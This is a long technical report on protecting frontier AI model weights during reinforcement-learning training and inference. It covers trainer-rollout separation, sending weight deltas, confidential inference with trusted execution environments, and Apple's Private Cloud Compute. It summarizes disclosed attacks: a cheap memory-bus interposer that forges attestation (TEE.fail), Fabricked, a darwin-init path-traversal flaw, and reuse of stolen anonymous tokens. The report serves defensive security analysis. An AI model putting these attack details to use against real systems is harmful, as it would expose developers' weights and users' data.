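Many developers already run the trainer and the rollout servers on different machines. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) contrasts this with having the same GPUs alternate between the two jobs. Separate machines let both jobs run at once, on hardware that suits each. For example, H20 GPUs have less computing power than H800s but faster memory. In the RollArt tests, tasks dominated by text generation took 49 to 79 percent as long on H20s as on H800s of the same total cost.

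RollArt runs training, inference and the sandboxes on separate clusters. It cut training time by a factor of 1.31 to 2.05 compared with other systems, and Alibaba used it for a week to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, estimates that a split usually saves 25 to 50 percent of each step and dismisses claims of three- to fivefold gains as folklore.

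The overhead of moving weights depends mostly on the link between the machines. *What Broke & Why* considers it negligible inside a cluster. In *When Shards Fly*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that GPUs spent up to 27 percent of production time stalled on weight transfers. Their system, ShardFly, raised the rate of text generation by 5 to 7 percent by speeding up these transfers. Over long distances, the transfer delay can dominate, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *NeMo-DCR* when they moved a trillion-parameter model between two of Amazon's cloud regions.

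| Source | Full weights moved | Link | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why* | 27 GB | NVLink, between neighboring GPUs | 0.019 seconds |
| Xiao and colleagues | Model with 30 billion parameters | Fast network inside a cluster | 0.335 seconds |
| Gao and colleagues (RollArt) | 61 GB | Between clusters, direct memory access | 9.4 seconds |
| Gao and colleagues (RollArt) | 61 GB | Between clusters, ordinary network protocol | 29.6 seconds |
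| Jiang and colleagues | 2.2 TB | Between cloud regions | 87.5 minutes |

A security boundary has to hold when an attacker controls one side. These systems split training from inference for speed, and a split made for that reason generally does not hold, even if it looks like separation on a network diagram. An attacker who controls a rollout server already has the newest weights, because the server needs them to run. One who controls the trainer can send the rollout servers any weights, and they will load them.

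The fastest transfer methods make the connection even closer. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes a method already in use in which the trainer writes new weights directly into the memory of the rollout GPUs. This is fast because it bypasses the receiving machine's usual software, but a security team would normally put its checks in that software. The two groups of machines may also share a scheduler, administrator accounts and storage. A split keeps material such as training code and the trainer's internal records off the rollout servers, but this protects it only if engineers also restrict the accounts and network routes that lead back to the trainer.

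### INTELLECT-2 and untrusted inference servers

Prime Intellect, which coordinates computing power from outside contributors, went to the opposite extreme with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Its rollout servers belonged to contributors the company had no reason to trust. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how a trusted training cluster sent each new 62-gigabyte set of weights through relay servers to every contributor. This took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second. A one-terabyte model would take 3.8 hours at that speed.

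Training and inference ran as separate programs that exchanged only files. Because the weights arrived slowly, contributors used a version at least two steps old. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four steps had not hurt learning. Inference used about 4.5 times as much computation as training, so most of the work ran on machines that Prime Intellect did not control.

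Prime Intellect put its effort into protecting the trainer from the contributors. Each contributor's software recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1 percent. Trusted validators recomputed the fingerprints for randomly chosen rollouts to confirm that the contributor had used the right weights. This was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Other checks screened for answers cut short to save work, text written by a smaller model, and contributors who picked easy problems. The company penalized and expelled anyone whose files failed. One gap was that the check on reported rewards only tested whether they fell within set bounds, so a false but plausible score would have passed.

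This boundary protects the trainer fairly well, because contributors can affect it only through files that the validators inspect. It does not protect the weights, since every contributor receives the whole model. Prime Intellect could accept this because it was publishing the weights anyway. A company with secret weights could not accept this, but it could run the same checks on rollout servers inside its own protected zone, which would make it harder for an intruder on one of those servers to poison the trainer.

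### Sending only the changes

The most successful way to reduce the traffic is to send only the weights that have changed. In reinforcement learning, about 99 percent of the stored values usually stay the same from one step to the next. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, attribute this to BF16, the number format the rollout servers use. BF16 is so coarse that a stored weight changes only if an update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its value. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical update is about 0.000003, so it may take around 13 updates in the same direction to change the stored value. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small updates add up.

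For a model with 7 billion parameters, Miahi and Belilovsky cut each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the rollout servers still ended up with exactly the same weights. Larger models show similar savings. Jiang and colleagues measured changes of 0.6 to 1.2 percent per step in six models early in training and about 2 percent later in two of them. They also cite a report of updates averaging 1.98 percent of a checkpoint of about a terabyte. The one-terabyte example then looks like this:

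| Sent at each update | Size | Average rate for 100 updates a day | Time for one update at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1 TB | 9.3 gigabits a second | 9.3 days |
| Changes, at 2 percent | 20 GB | 185 megabits a second | 4.4 hours |
| Changes, at 1 percent | 10 GB | 93 megabits a second | 2.2 hours |

This is much faster. Jiang and colleagues updated their trillion-parameter model between regions in 150 to 300 seconds, even when 3 to 5 percent of its values changed. *AuroraRL* (2026) spread training over up to four regions and came within 8.91 percent of the throughput of an ideal single data center, although its models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters.

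The benefit for security is smaller. A channel wide enough for the changes still carries 1 to 2 terabytes a day, so an attacker who took it over could steal the whole model in 12 to 24 hours. The rollout servers also hold a complete copy of the model, however small each update is, so they need as much protection as the trainer.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used this method commercially. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters. The model's rollouts ran at an outside company, Fireworks AI, in clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. At every step, the trainer uploaded a few gigabytes of weight changes to shared cloud storage, and each rollout cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the weights.

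That arrangement gives the training machines some protection, because an intruder at Fireworks would have no network route to them. But it also puts complete copies of an unreleased model in another company's data centers on two continents. Anyone who had the starting weights and could read the shared storage could rebuild every later version.

A team that has to add security later can guard an exchange of files more easily than direct access to memory, because it can add a gateway that records each file and checks its signature. NeMo-DCR, which can send its updates through ordinary cloud storage, took a modest amount of engineering, about 7,000 lines of code on top of existing training and serving software. That code was written for speed and reliability, so a security team would still have to add its own controls.

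The savings also depend on the training method. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) examines training that leaves the original model fixed and adjusts only an adapter, a small set of added weights. About 61 percent of the adapter's values changed between updates, so sending only the changes saved 16 percent. The whole adapter was 139.5 megabytes, however, so a trainer could send it 100 times a day at an average of 1.3 megabits a second, which would fit under the strict limit. A trillion-parameter model would need a larger adapter, and a developer would have to accept whatever is lost by leaving the original model unchanged.

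### Cleaning machines between jobs

A developer that wants to keep DeepSeek's nightly shift could clean each node before moving it. Engineers would stop its jobs, clear its memory and disks, and restart it from a known copy of the software. The node would have to pass attestation before it received any keys for its new environment.

Skipping the cleaning would undermine the egress limit. A node with eight H800s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. If someone reassigned it from training to serving without clearing that memory or cutting the power, it could take as much data out of the training environment as a 10-megabit connection sends in six days. Its disks might hold more. A node moved from serving to training might bring in an intruder's software, because it has been answering requests from the internet.

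No one seems to have published measurements of how long this cleaning takes on an AI cluster. Gao and colleagues found in their ROSE work that just reloading a model and restarting its software takes tens of seconds. Suppose the full procedure takes half an hour each way and a node leaves serving for eight hours a night. The node would lose one of those eight hours, and DeepSeek would keep about $17,200 of the $19,680 a day that sharing is worth. Even a fairly slow procedure would preserve most of the benefit of a daily shift, but it could not recover the slack that ROSE uses, because that slack appears and disappears within seconds.

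Wiping a node may also fail to remove an intruder who has altered its firmware, and attestation helps only if it covers that firmware. The software that reassigns nodes needs authority over both environments, so an attacker who controls it can get around the boundary. If the training environment has an air gap, nobody can move a node into it by changing a network setting.

### Two kinds of inference

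The most workable compromise is probably to separate inference for customers from inference for training. The trainer and its rollout servers share a protected zone with fast internal links, while customer-facing servers are outside it. The reinforcement learning loop then runs at full speed, and unreleased checkpoints never reach a server that takes requests from the internet. Only a finished model has to leave the zone, and even a transfer of 9.3 days may be tolerable a few times a year. The developer loses the use of spare capacity on the GPUs that serve customers, although cleaned nodes could still join the zone at night as rollout servers.

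The zone still needs a connection to the sandboxes where the model's code runs, but much less data has to leave through it. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 rollouts per step. If each rollout contains 10,000 tokens of 4 bytes, a step produces 164 megabytes of text, and 100 steps a day average 1.5 megabits per second. Tasks with many turns involve more traffic, and RollArt reports that a single exchange with a sandbox can reach a few megabytes. Much of that is probably results coming back to the model, which an egress limit does not restrict.

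Cursor's sandboxes show one way to guard this connection. Each runs in its own virtual machine, and all its internet traffic passes through a proxy that enforces rules on requests and removes sensitive information from them. But the same platform also runs Cursor's cloud agents for customers, and training uses a second copy of the product's back-end software. Cursor does this so that the model learns under the conditions in which people will use it.

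That goal works against separation because the closer training comes to the product, the more software they share. Gao and colleagues note in *ROSE* that companies' training and serving teams often develop one inference engine together. A flaw like the ones Oligo found in vLLM and SGLang could therefore exist on both sides of the boundary. An attacker who exploited it on a customer-facing server would still need a route into the training zone to use it there.

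## Confidential inference: moving weights into sealed servers

A developer that trains models in a protected zone still has to send each finished model to servers outside that zone, where an intruder could copy the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a design to prevent this. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave the training side, and the inference server can decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment, where neither the server's administrators nor its operating system can read them.

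### From an encrypted file to an answer

The design involves a model owner, a user and a service provider, usually a cloud company, none of whom trusts the others. It assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the protected area, including the rest of the server, the network and the storage. The handover has seven steps:

1. On the training side, the developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with a second key, which stays in a key service. The encrypted weights can go into ordinary cloud storage.
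2. The service provider's machine starts a small program in the protected area. The hardware computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of the startup code, the operating system and the program.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes and the public key, which is the attestation.
4. The program sends this report and the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.
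5. If they match, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the program's public key and sends it back. Only the program has the private key, so nobody in between can read the reply.
6. The program fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them and loads the model.
7. A user's device checks a similar report, then encrypts its request so that only the program can read it. The program encrypts the answer before sending it out.

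The last step is optional. A developer can let the service provider decrypt requests on arrival, in which case the weights stay protected but the provider can read the prompts.

Encryption also makes it easier to release models under egress limits. An encrypted model can leave the training environment by a faster path because the file is useless without its key. The gateway on that path should still check that an approved machine signed the file, since a thief could encrypt a stolen copy with their own key.

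The key is typically only 32 bytes long, so limiting data rates won't slow its theft. The developer has to control access to the key service instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a thief could keep the encrypted weights for years, until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

### Keys, leftover copies and the build machine

The design has three parts. The inference service consists of the protected program and the ordinary software that starts it and passes messages in and out. Model provisioning covers encrypting the weights and managing the keys. The build environment is where engineers write and compile the protected program.

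Much of the security depends on where the developer puts the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's standard key service | Easiest to set up, and may already check attestation | A hijacked administrator account, or the provider itself, could get around the rules and decrypt the weights |
| Developer's own machine | Nobody can decrypt the weights by editing the cloud account's rules | Requests cross an outside network, and the developer has to build the service and its checks correctly |
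| Inside the protected area | The key never leaves it | Hard to build, because some protected areas have no permanent storage |

RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third option. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

Provisioning leaves a gap because the weights exist unencrypted on the training side before step 1. The developer can destroy those copies after encrypting the model, or it can train inside a trusted execution environment so that even its own staff cannot read the weights. The first option conflicts with researchers' need to keep old checkpoints, and the second is outside the design's scope. Many developers would therefore probably have a sealed model in production and readable copies of it in training storage, with only the separation between the environments protecting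 those copies.

The build environment is an attractive target because an attacker who controls it can insert malicious code before anyone computes the approved hashes. The altered program then passes every later check. The main defense Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code and confirm that they get identical programs. If that is impossible, analysts can compare the finished program with its source. The developer should also leave out unnecessary libraries and vet its build tools.

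A reproducible build shows that a program matches its source code, but the source may still contain flaws. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, makes the same point about attestation, which proves what code a machine loaded but not that the code is correct. A protected server could have produced a valid attestation report while running one of the inference engines in which Oligo found the unsafe Pickle code.

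### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a risk systemic if it comes from the components a confidential system relies on, such as processors, accelerators, the cloud provider's software and standard encryption methods. A developer can install patches promptly and search these components for unknown flaws, but usually depends on the vendor to fix them.

Introduced risks come from how the developer designs and configures its own system. Engineers might leave the protected program in debug mode, which lets an attacker watch it run. They might also let too many people edit the key service's rules, or forget to withdraw key access from a retired program with a known flaw. An attacker could then restart the old program, exploit the flaw and use the program's key access to decrypt the weights.

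The distinction between introduced and systemic risks helps developers decide when to do security work. Reviewers can find many introduced risks in the design before anyone builds the system, and the developer can fix them itself. For systemic risks, the important early decision is which hardware to buy, because the developer may have to live with its flaws for years.

### Protected and ordinary accelerators

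The weights have to reach an accelerator, a separate device from the server's main processor. In the stronger arrangement, the accelerator has its own protected mode, in which it exchanges encrypted data with the processor, turns off debugging and signs its own attestation report. Nvidia has offered such a mode since its H100 chips.

The alternative uses an ordinary accelerator and lets only a protected program on the main processor communicate with it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Someone with a probe on that connection might read them, as in the Hermes attack.

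Anthropic was exploring a version of the second arrangement in June 2025, because not all accelerators fully supported the first. Its paper *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which a small loader runs in its own virtual machine and handles all decrypted weights. The loader looks like an accelerator to the rest of the inference server. It runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code. Most of the inference software stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk.

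The loader depends on the cloud provider to guard the building and the software that divides its machines. It therefore offers little protection from the provider itself, the point in dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 policy. A second server, which turns prompts into tokens, also handles readable user data and needs equal protection. Anthropic called the design an early sketch. It was considering an extra limit on outgoing data in the loader and a rule that the model runs only on requests signed by a safety classifier.

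A protected accelerator protects better against a hostile operator, but the loader works with more kinds of chip. Nvidia's protected mode leaves weights unencrypted in GPU memory, and it has other gaps. For example, Yin and Wang (2026) point out in *The Serialized Bridge* that on servers with several GPUs, customers cannot verify the software that controls the switches between the GPUs.

### The cost in speed

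The best measurements on current hardware are by Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Yin and Wang made similar comparisons on the newer B300.

| Job | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers from a 229-billion-parameter model | 4 B200s | 1.5% less output |
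| The same | 8 B200s | About 3% less output |
| Short answers from the same model | 8 B200s | 14% less output |
| An 8-billion-parameter model on standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% less output |
| A 72-billion-parameter model on modified software | 1 B200 | Usually under 1% less output |
| Several models on default settings | B300 | 13–27% less output |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 8 B200s | Steps take 11–13% longer |
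| Training the 41-billion-parameter model in a less precise number format (FP8) | 8 B200s | Steps take 24% longer |

Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed because the chip has nothing to decrypt as it works. The slowdown occurs when data or commands pass between the processor and the GPU, or between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. One common inference engine sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that would otherwise take 4.5. Bundling the commands in advance removes most of this delay. Yin and Wang instead attributed most of the slowdown to small data copies, and their tests ruled out sending commands as the main cause.

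Both teams recovered most of the loss by changing software. Inference engines normally save time by overlapping data transfers with computation, but the protected connection handles transfers one at a time. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of their loss by turning off one setting that controls this overlap. Changing about 30 lines of code recovered up to 92 percent in one test, which they did not have time to repeat. A developer adding protection to an existing service can therefore expect a large slowdown at first, but can remove most of it with a fairly small amount of programming.

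A service that needs 278 nodes at its peak, as DeepSeek's did, would need about nine more to make up for a 3 percent loss and about 98 more for a 26 percent loss. The percentage loss tends to grow as GPUs get faster, because the protected connection does not speed up with them. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the loss with the same software was about 10 percent on a slower GPU and 26 percent on a B300.

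All these researchers have a commercial interest. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which makes software for confidential computing. Nvidia claims up to 98 percent of normal performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which is close to the tuned results above. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most inference still ran without this protection, and blamed an overhead of 10 to 20 percent. If the tuned figures hold for other services, overhead is no longer a strong reason to go without the protection.

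### Protecting training

Protection slows training more than inference because the GPUs exchange so much data. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as unprotected training. One language model took 41.6 times as long, which fell to 3.03 times after the researchers combined its many small transfers into larger ones. The increase of 11 to 13 percent on eight B200s is a large improvement, although the tests used different models and methods. It is still several times the overhead of well-tuned inference.

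Nobody seems to have measured how much protection slows a large training run, which spans many machines. Normally a GPU can exchange data directly with the network. Nvidia's protected mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. In Yin and Wang's tests, a single protected connection between CPU and GPU ran at about a fifth of its normal speed, and many connections in parallel reached 60 to 70 percent.

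Suppose a training step normally spends a tenth of its time waiting for data from other machines. The step would take 40 percent longer if that traffic slowed to a fifth of its normal speed, and about 5 percent longer if it slowed to 65 percent. The actual slowdown could fall outside this range, because the detour also adds delays at each end. Asad and Grunseid expect a coming hardware standard, TDISP, to restore the direct path.

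Reinforcement learning also adds time for loading new weights. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model onto a protected GPU with the standard software, and 8.4 seconds with their own. If 16 GPUs shared the one-terabyte model in the earlier example and loaded it in parallel, each would load about 59 gibibytes every 14 minutes. Loading would take a third of the time with the standard software and 1 percent with Yin and Wang's.

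Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among their security priorities. They found a large gap between demonstrations and working products, and noted that most current work focuses on inference even though training handles equally sensitive material.

### A thousand-dollar attack on attestation

In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that undermines attestation. It exploits how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer who cannot read the data can still recognize when it repeats.

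In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this on a fully updated Intel machine. They built a device that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. They then modified the operating system so that the data they wanted would pass through that module, and recorded it while Intel's attestation software signed a report. To sign, the software repeatedly looks up values in a table, and each lookup depends on a few bits of the secret key. The researchers recovered the key by matching the encrypted lookups to the encrypted table. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says an attack takes three minutes.

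With that key, they could sign a report certifying any computer as a genuine protected machine. They also passed off another computer's GPU report as their own to pass Nvidia's checks while running AI software with no protection. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup.

An attacker who wanted a company's weights might not need to touch its servers. They could buy a server, extract its key and use it to forge a report to the company's key service. If the service accepted the report, it would send back the data key. Network separation is a good defense because the attacker first has to reach the key service. The company can also list which processors may receive keys, as Chuang and colleagues recommend, but the list does not help if someone attacks a listed machine in the company's own data center.

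Two related attacks from the same year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The underlying weakness is in the processor's hardware, and Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix it. Intel had adopted this form of encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. That design decision is very expensive to reverse because customers will have to replace the processors.

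### Attacks that vendors exclude

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) stood by the company's earlier statement on such attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations. *AMD SEV-SNP* defends this position, arguing that an attacker would need special equipment and possession of the running machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that such attacks are much harder in a tightly guarded data center.

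That is a reasonable answer if the attacker is a remote hacker or another customer on the same machine. It is much weaker if the attacker works for the data center, and one of the design's main purposes is to protect the weights from the service provider. RAND also requires protection against physical attacks at SL4 and SL5, so these processors do not meet that requirement by themselves. The SL5 Standard goes further and sets its own requirements for accelerators.

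Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the systemic risks, and say that some systemic risks may fall outside the threat model. They adopt an industry definition in which protection should make an attack "not an economically or logically viable" option. But $1,000 of equipment is not an economic obstacle to stealing something as valuable as a leading model's weights, so the protection depends on guards, locks and staff checks.

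Some attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious cloud provider alters a server's startup software so that AMD's memory protection never takes effect, even though the processor reports that it is active. The provider can then read protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD already treated that startup software as untrusted in its threat model, and it issued firmware updates. A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how to extract a root attestation secret from AMD's older Milan processors using software alone.

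AMD therefore fixed the flaw that Fabricked exploited but not the one TEE.fail used, so buyers need to read the vendor's threat model, as Ray's users needed to.

### What a red team can test separately

Sealing the inference server protects the weights from an intruder who has full control of the server's ordinary software, which network separation cannot do. The intruder finds only encrypted weights unless they can also break the protected program, the hardware or the key service. The developer still needs network separation to protect the readable copies in training and to keep outsiders away from the key service. Neither measure stops a customer from using the model's answers to train an imitation.

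The design also makes some testing easier. The protected program contains no secrets and can load any model, so a developer could give it to outside testers with a dummy model. The testers could act as a hostile server and send the program damaged files, false network replies and malformed requests. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute service for outside inspection.

Another team could test the key service with reports from a program in debug mode, a retired program or an unlisted processor. The result would be clear, because the service either releases the key or doesn't. Testers could also take over an administrator's account and try to change the rules, rebuild the program from source and compare the hashes, or search training storage for unencrypted copies of the weights. All of these tests could begin before the developer moves any real weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend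 reviews and red-teaming for the risks that confidential inference introduces, but they report no results from a working system.

Testers have less access to the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's protected mode, describes the mode as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Protected mode also turns off the tools engineers normally use to see what a GPU is doing, so testers either work with less information or turn on debugging and test a different configuration from the one in production.

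Testing each part separately can also miss failures in the connections between parts. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported an attack in which a client checks a genuine protected server but ends up encrypting its data for a malicious machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

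## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a design made for outside testing

Pattern Labs and Anthropic described how to seal an inference server but reported no tests of a working one. Apple announced a sealed service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in June 2024, and outside researchers have since had about two years to attack it. PCC handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, when they are too complex for the device's own model. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's engineers designed the servers, operating system and inference software to meet five requirements. They reused much of the iPhone's security hardware and software.

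### Five requirements

A large model can only process unencrypted requests, so Apple could not use end-to-end encryption as it does for messages. On an ordinary cloud service, an engineer repairing an outage can log in with broad privileges and accidentally copy users' data, and a thief with that engineer's password can steal it. A software update might also start recording prompts without anyone outside the company noticing. Apple wrote its requirements with these problems in mind.

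Stateless computation means a server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. The user's device encrypts the request for particular attested servers, which Apple calls nodes. The inference program deletes the request after answering it. In case any data remains, the node periodically recycles the program's memory. It also picks a new random key for its data disk at every restart and never saves the old one, so leftover files become unreadable.

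Apple also wanted enforceable guarantees, meaning technical limits rather than rules for staff. Load balancers and similar equipment sit outside the trusted area and never receive the decryption keys. Each node inside the trusted area runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and nobody can add to the approved code while the node is running.

To rule out privileged runtime access, Apple removed remote shells, which administrators normally use to log in to a server. It also left out debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Even during a serious outage, staff receive only metrics and log entries whose format Apple has defined and audited in advance. This must make some faults harder to diagnose, though Apple does not discuss by how much.

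Non-targetability means an attacker cannot go after a particular user without compromising much of the system. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and each request carries an anonymous single-use token. The device encrypts the request for a small group of nodes, which the load balancer picks without information that identifies the user. Someone who broke into one node could read a small share of requests but could not choose which users they came from.

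Apple's threat model includes skilled attackers with physical access to a node, whom Intel and AMD exclude from theirs. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, seals the server with a tamper switch, and inspects it again at the data center while an outside observer monitors the process.

The last requirement, verifiable transparency, lets outsiders check the other four. Apple records a fingerprint of every production release in a public log that it cannot alter without detection, and it also publishes the software. Users' devices send requests only to nodes whose attestation matches a release in the log. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software, so a release may serve users for three months before outsiders can examine it.

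All five requirements protect users' data, not the secrecy of the model's weights. Apple guards the weights against tampering with the same integrity checks it uses for the operating system, but PCC provides little evidence about how to prevent weight theft. PCC is more relevant to the connection between inference and training, because a node that keeps no requests cannot pass them on for training. Attackers therefore cannot use that channel to poison a model with false feedback.

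With this design, Apple gives up useful training data. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) contrast PCC with Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which they describe as storing chats to improve the models. They also found PCC's model less accurate than most competitors on standard tests, but the models differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much accuracy Apple lost by protecting privacy.

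### A guide, a virtual node and a price list

Apple first gave its testing materials to auditors and selected researchers, then released them to everyone in October 2024. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes these materials, which include a security guide to the system's components and how they should hold up against various attacks. Apple also published source code for some components, including the attestation software and the program that filters a node's logs.

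The most unusual item Apple provides for outside testing is the Virtual Research Environment, which runs a PCC node as a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. A researcher can download any published release, start it, send requests to a demonstration model, and modify or debug the software. Apple had to adapt the startup process and the kernel (the core of the operating system), but the programs above them run exactly as they do on a real node. Testers can therefore break the software without endangering users, and they do not need Apple's permission or an engineer's help.

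The fourth item is a bounty. Its categories follow the main threats in the security guide:

| Attacker's position | What the attacker achieves | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Runs any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| Remote | Obtains request data outside the trusted area | $250,000 |
| Privileged position on the network | Obtains request data or other sensitive information about the user | $150,000 |
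| Privileged position on the network | Runs code that attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| None needed | Data leaks through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

Apple also considers serious flaws that fit none of these categories. The list defines much of what counts as a flaw before anyone starts looking. With Ray, researchers and the vendor argued about this after the attacks had begun.

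### A flaw in the startup program

The best-documented finding came from Drinor, a researcher at the security company Sentry, who used the virtual node. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that when a node starts, a program called darwin-init downloads software packages and unpacks them with full permissions. The program added each file name listed in a package to the destination folder's path without checking it, so a name with enough "go up one folder" steps could place a file elsewhere on the node's writable disk.

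Two other controls might have stopped this, but the integrity check was optional, and the function for validating the package's configuration was empty in Apple's published source code. Drinor built an archive containing a genuine package, so that startup would finish normally, and added a settings file for the logging service. The node then sent its logs to Drinor's server.

Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that the logs contained metadata such as the app behind a request, the number of tokens and response times, but no prompts or answers. It also reports that Apple's attestation covered the approved software but not files on the writable disk that could change how the software behaved, so a tampered node looked the same as a clean one.

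Apple paid $150,000, which matches the 2024 maximum for obtaining data from a privileged network position. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the flaw affected every release before 5E290.3 and rates 6.5 out of 10 for severity. Apple fixed it by improving its file path checks, a typical and probably small repair for a coding error. The gap in attestation is closer to a design flaw, and the official record does not mention a fix for it.

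Drinor tested only the virtual node, whose startup process differs somewhat from the real one. But Apple listed the production software as affected, so the virtual node was realistic enough to reveal the problem.

### Anonymous tokens and a check that was off

Other researchers examined how PCC controls access. A device first proves that it is genuine Apple hardware and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this for batches of single-use tokens and uses one for each request. The tokens are anonymous, so Apple can limit use of the service without learning who sent which request.

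Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, showed that an attacker could steal these tokens from one Mac and use them on another. Malware on the victim's Mac could copy the tokens if the victim clicked "Allow" on a system prompt. The researchers used stolen tokens to restore service to a Mac that Apple had blocked for sending too many requests. An attacker could also use up a victim's daily allowance, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* (2026).

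This attack abuses the service but does not expose anyone's prompts. It results partly from one of Apple's own requirements. Apple had separated the tokens from the device's identity to protect users' privacy, so it could not tell a stolen token from a legitimate one. Apple paid a bounty of an undisclosed amount and moved the tokens to a better-protected store in macOS 26.2. The researchers could still get around that protection with deeper access to the computer, and they recommend tying tokens cryptographically to the hardware.

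Dittmar and colleagues tested the live service with their own devices and found that it did not always behave as documented. It accepted some one-time tokens two to five times. It also accepted one-time tokens alongside a long-lived token from a different device, although Apple's documentation describes a check that they belong together. Nodes accepted a long-lived token with a blank signature, although the published source code contains a signature check. Help Net Security reports that a setting left such checks off by default and that Apple's documentation reserved them for preventing abuse in the future.

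Testing the virtual node alone could not have uncovered all of this, because the gateway that accepts single-use tokens is a separate part of Apple's live service. The live service was also awkward to test because Apple allowed about 1,000 requests a day for each long-lived token, and sometimes disabled a token for a month or two after only 400 requests in a day. The team had to collect tokens from several devices to run its experiments.

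Users' devices followed the published protocol except for some details of the tokens, and the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests. But outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's programs from source to confirm that they match, because Apple publishes only part of the code. They have to work out what an attested node does from the compiled programs.

Apple also commissions quarterly reports from an independent auditor on how Apple sets up, checks and protects the nodes. Apple states that these reports give no assurance about its AI services.

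### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers for its most demanding requests, such as those in which a model uses tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements but changes much of what enforces them. Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip now do work that Apple's own chips do elsewhere. Apple still approves all the software, and users' devices reject anything else.

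*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that users now have to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains. Intel's exclusion of physical attacks also becomes a problem for Apple. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet, and where a compromised component could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. These measures should make a forgery like TEE.fail much harder, even for an attacker inside Google's building, who would need to defeat both vendors' protections.

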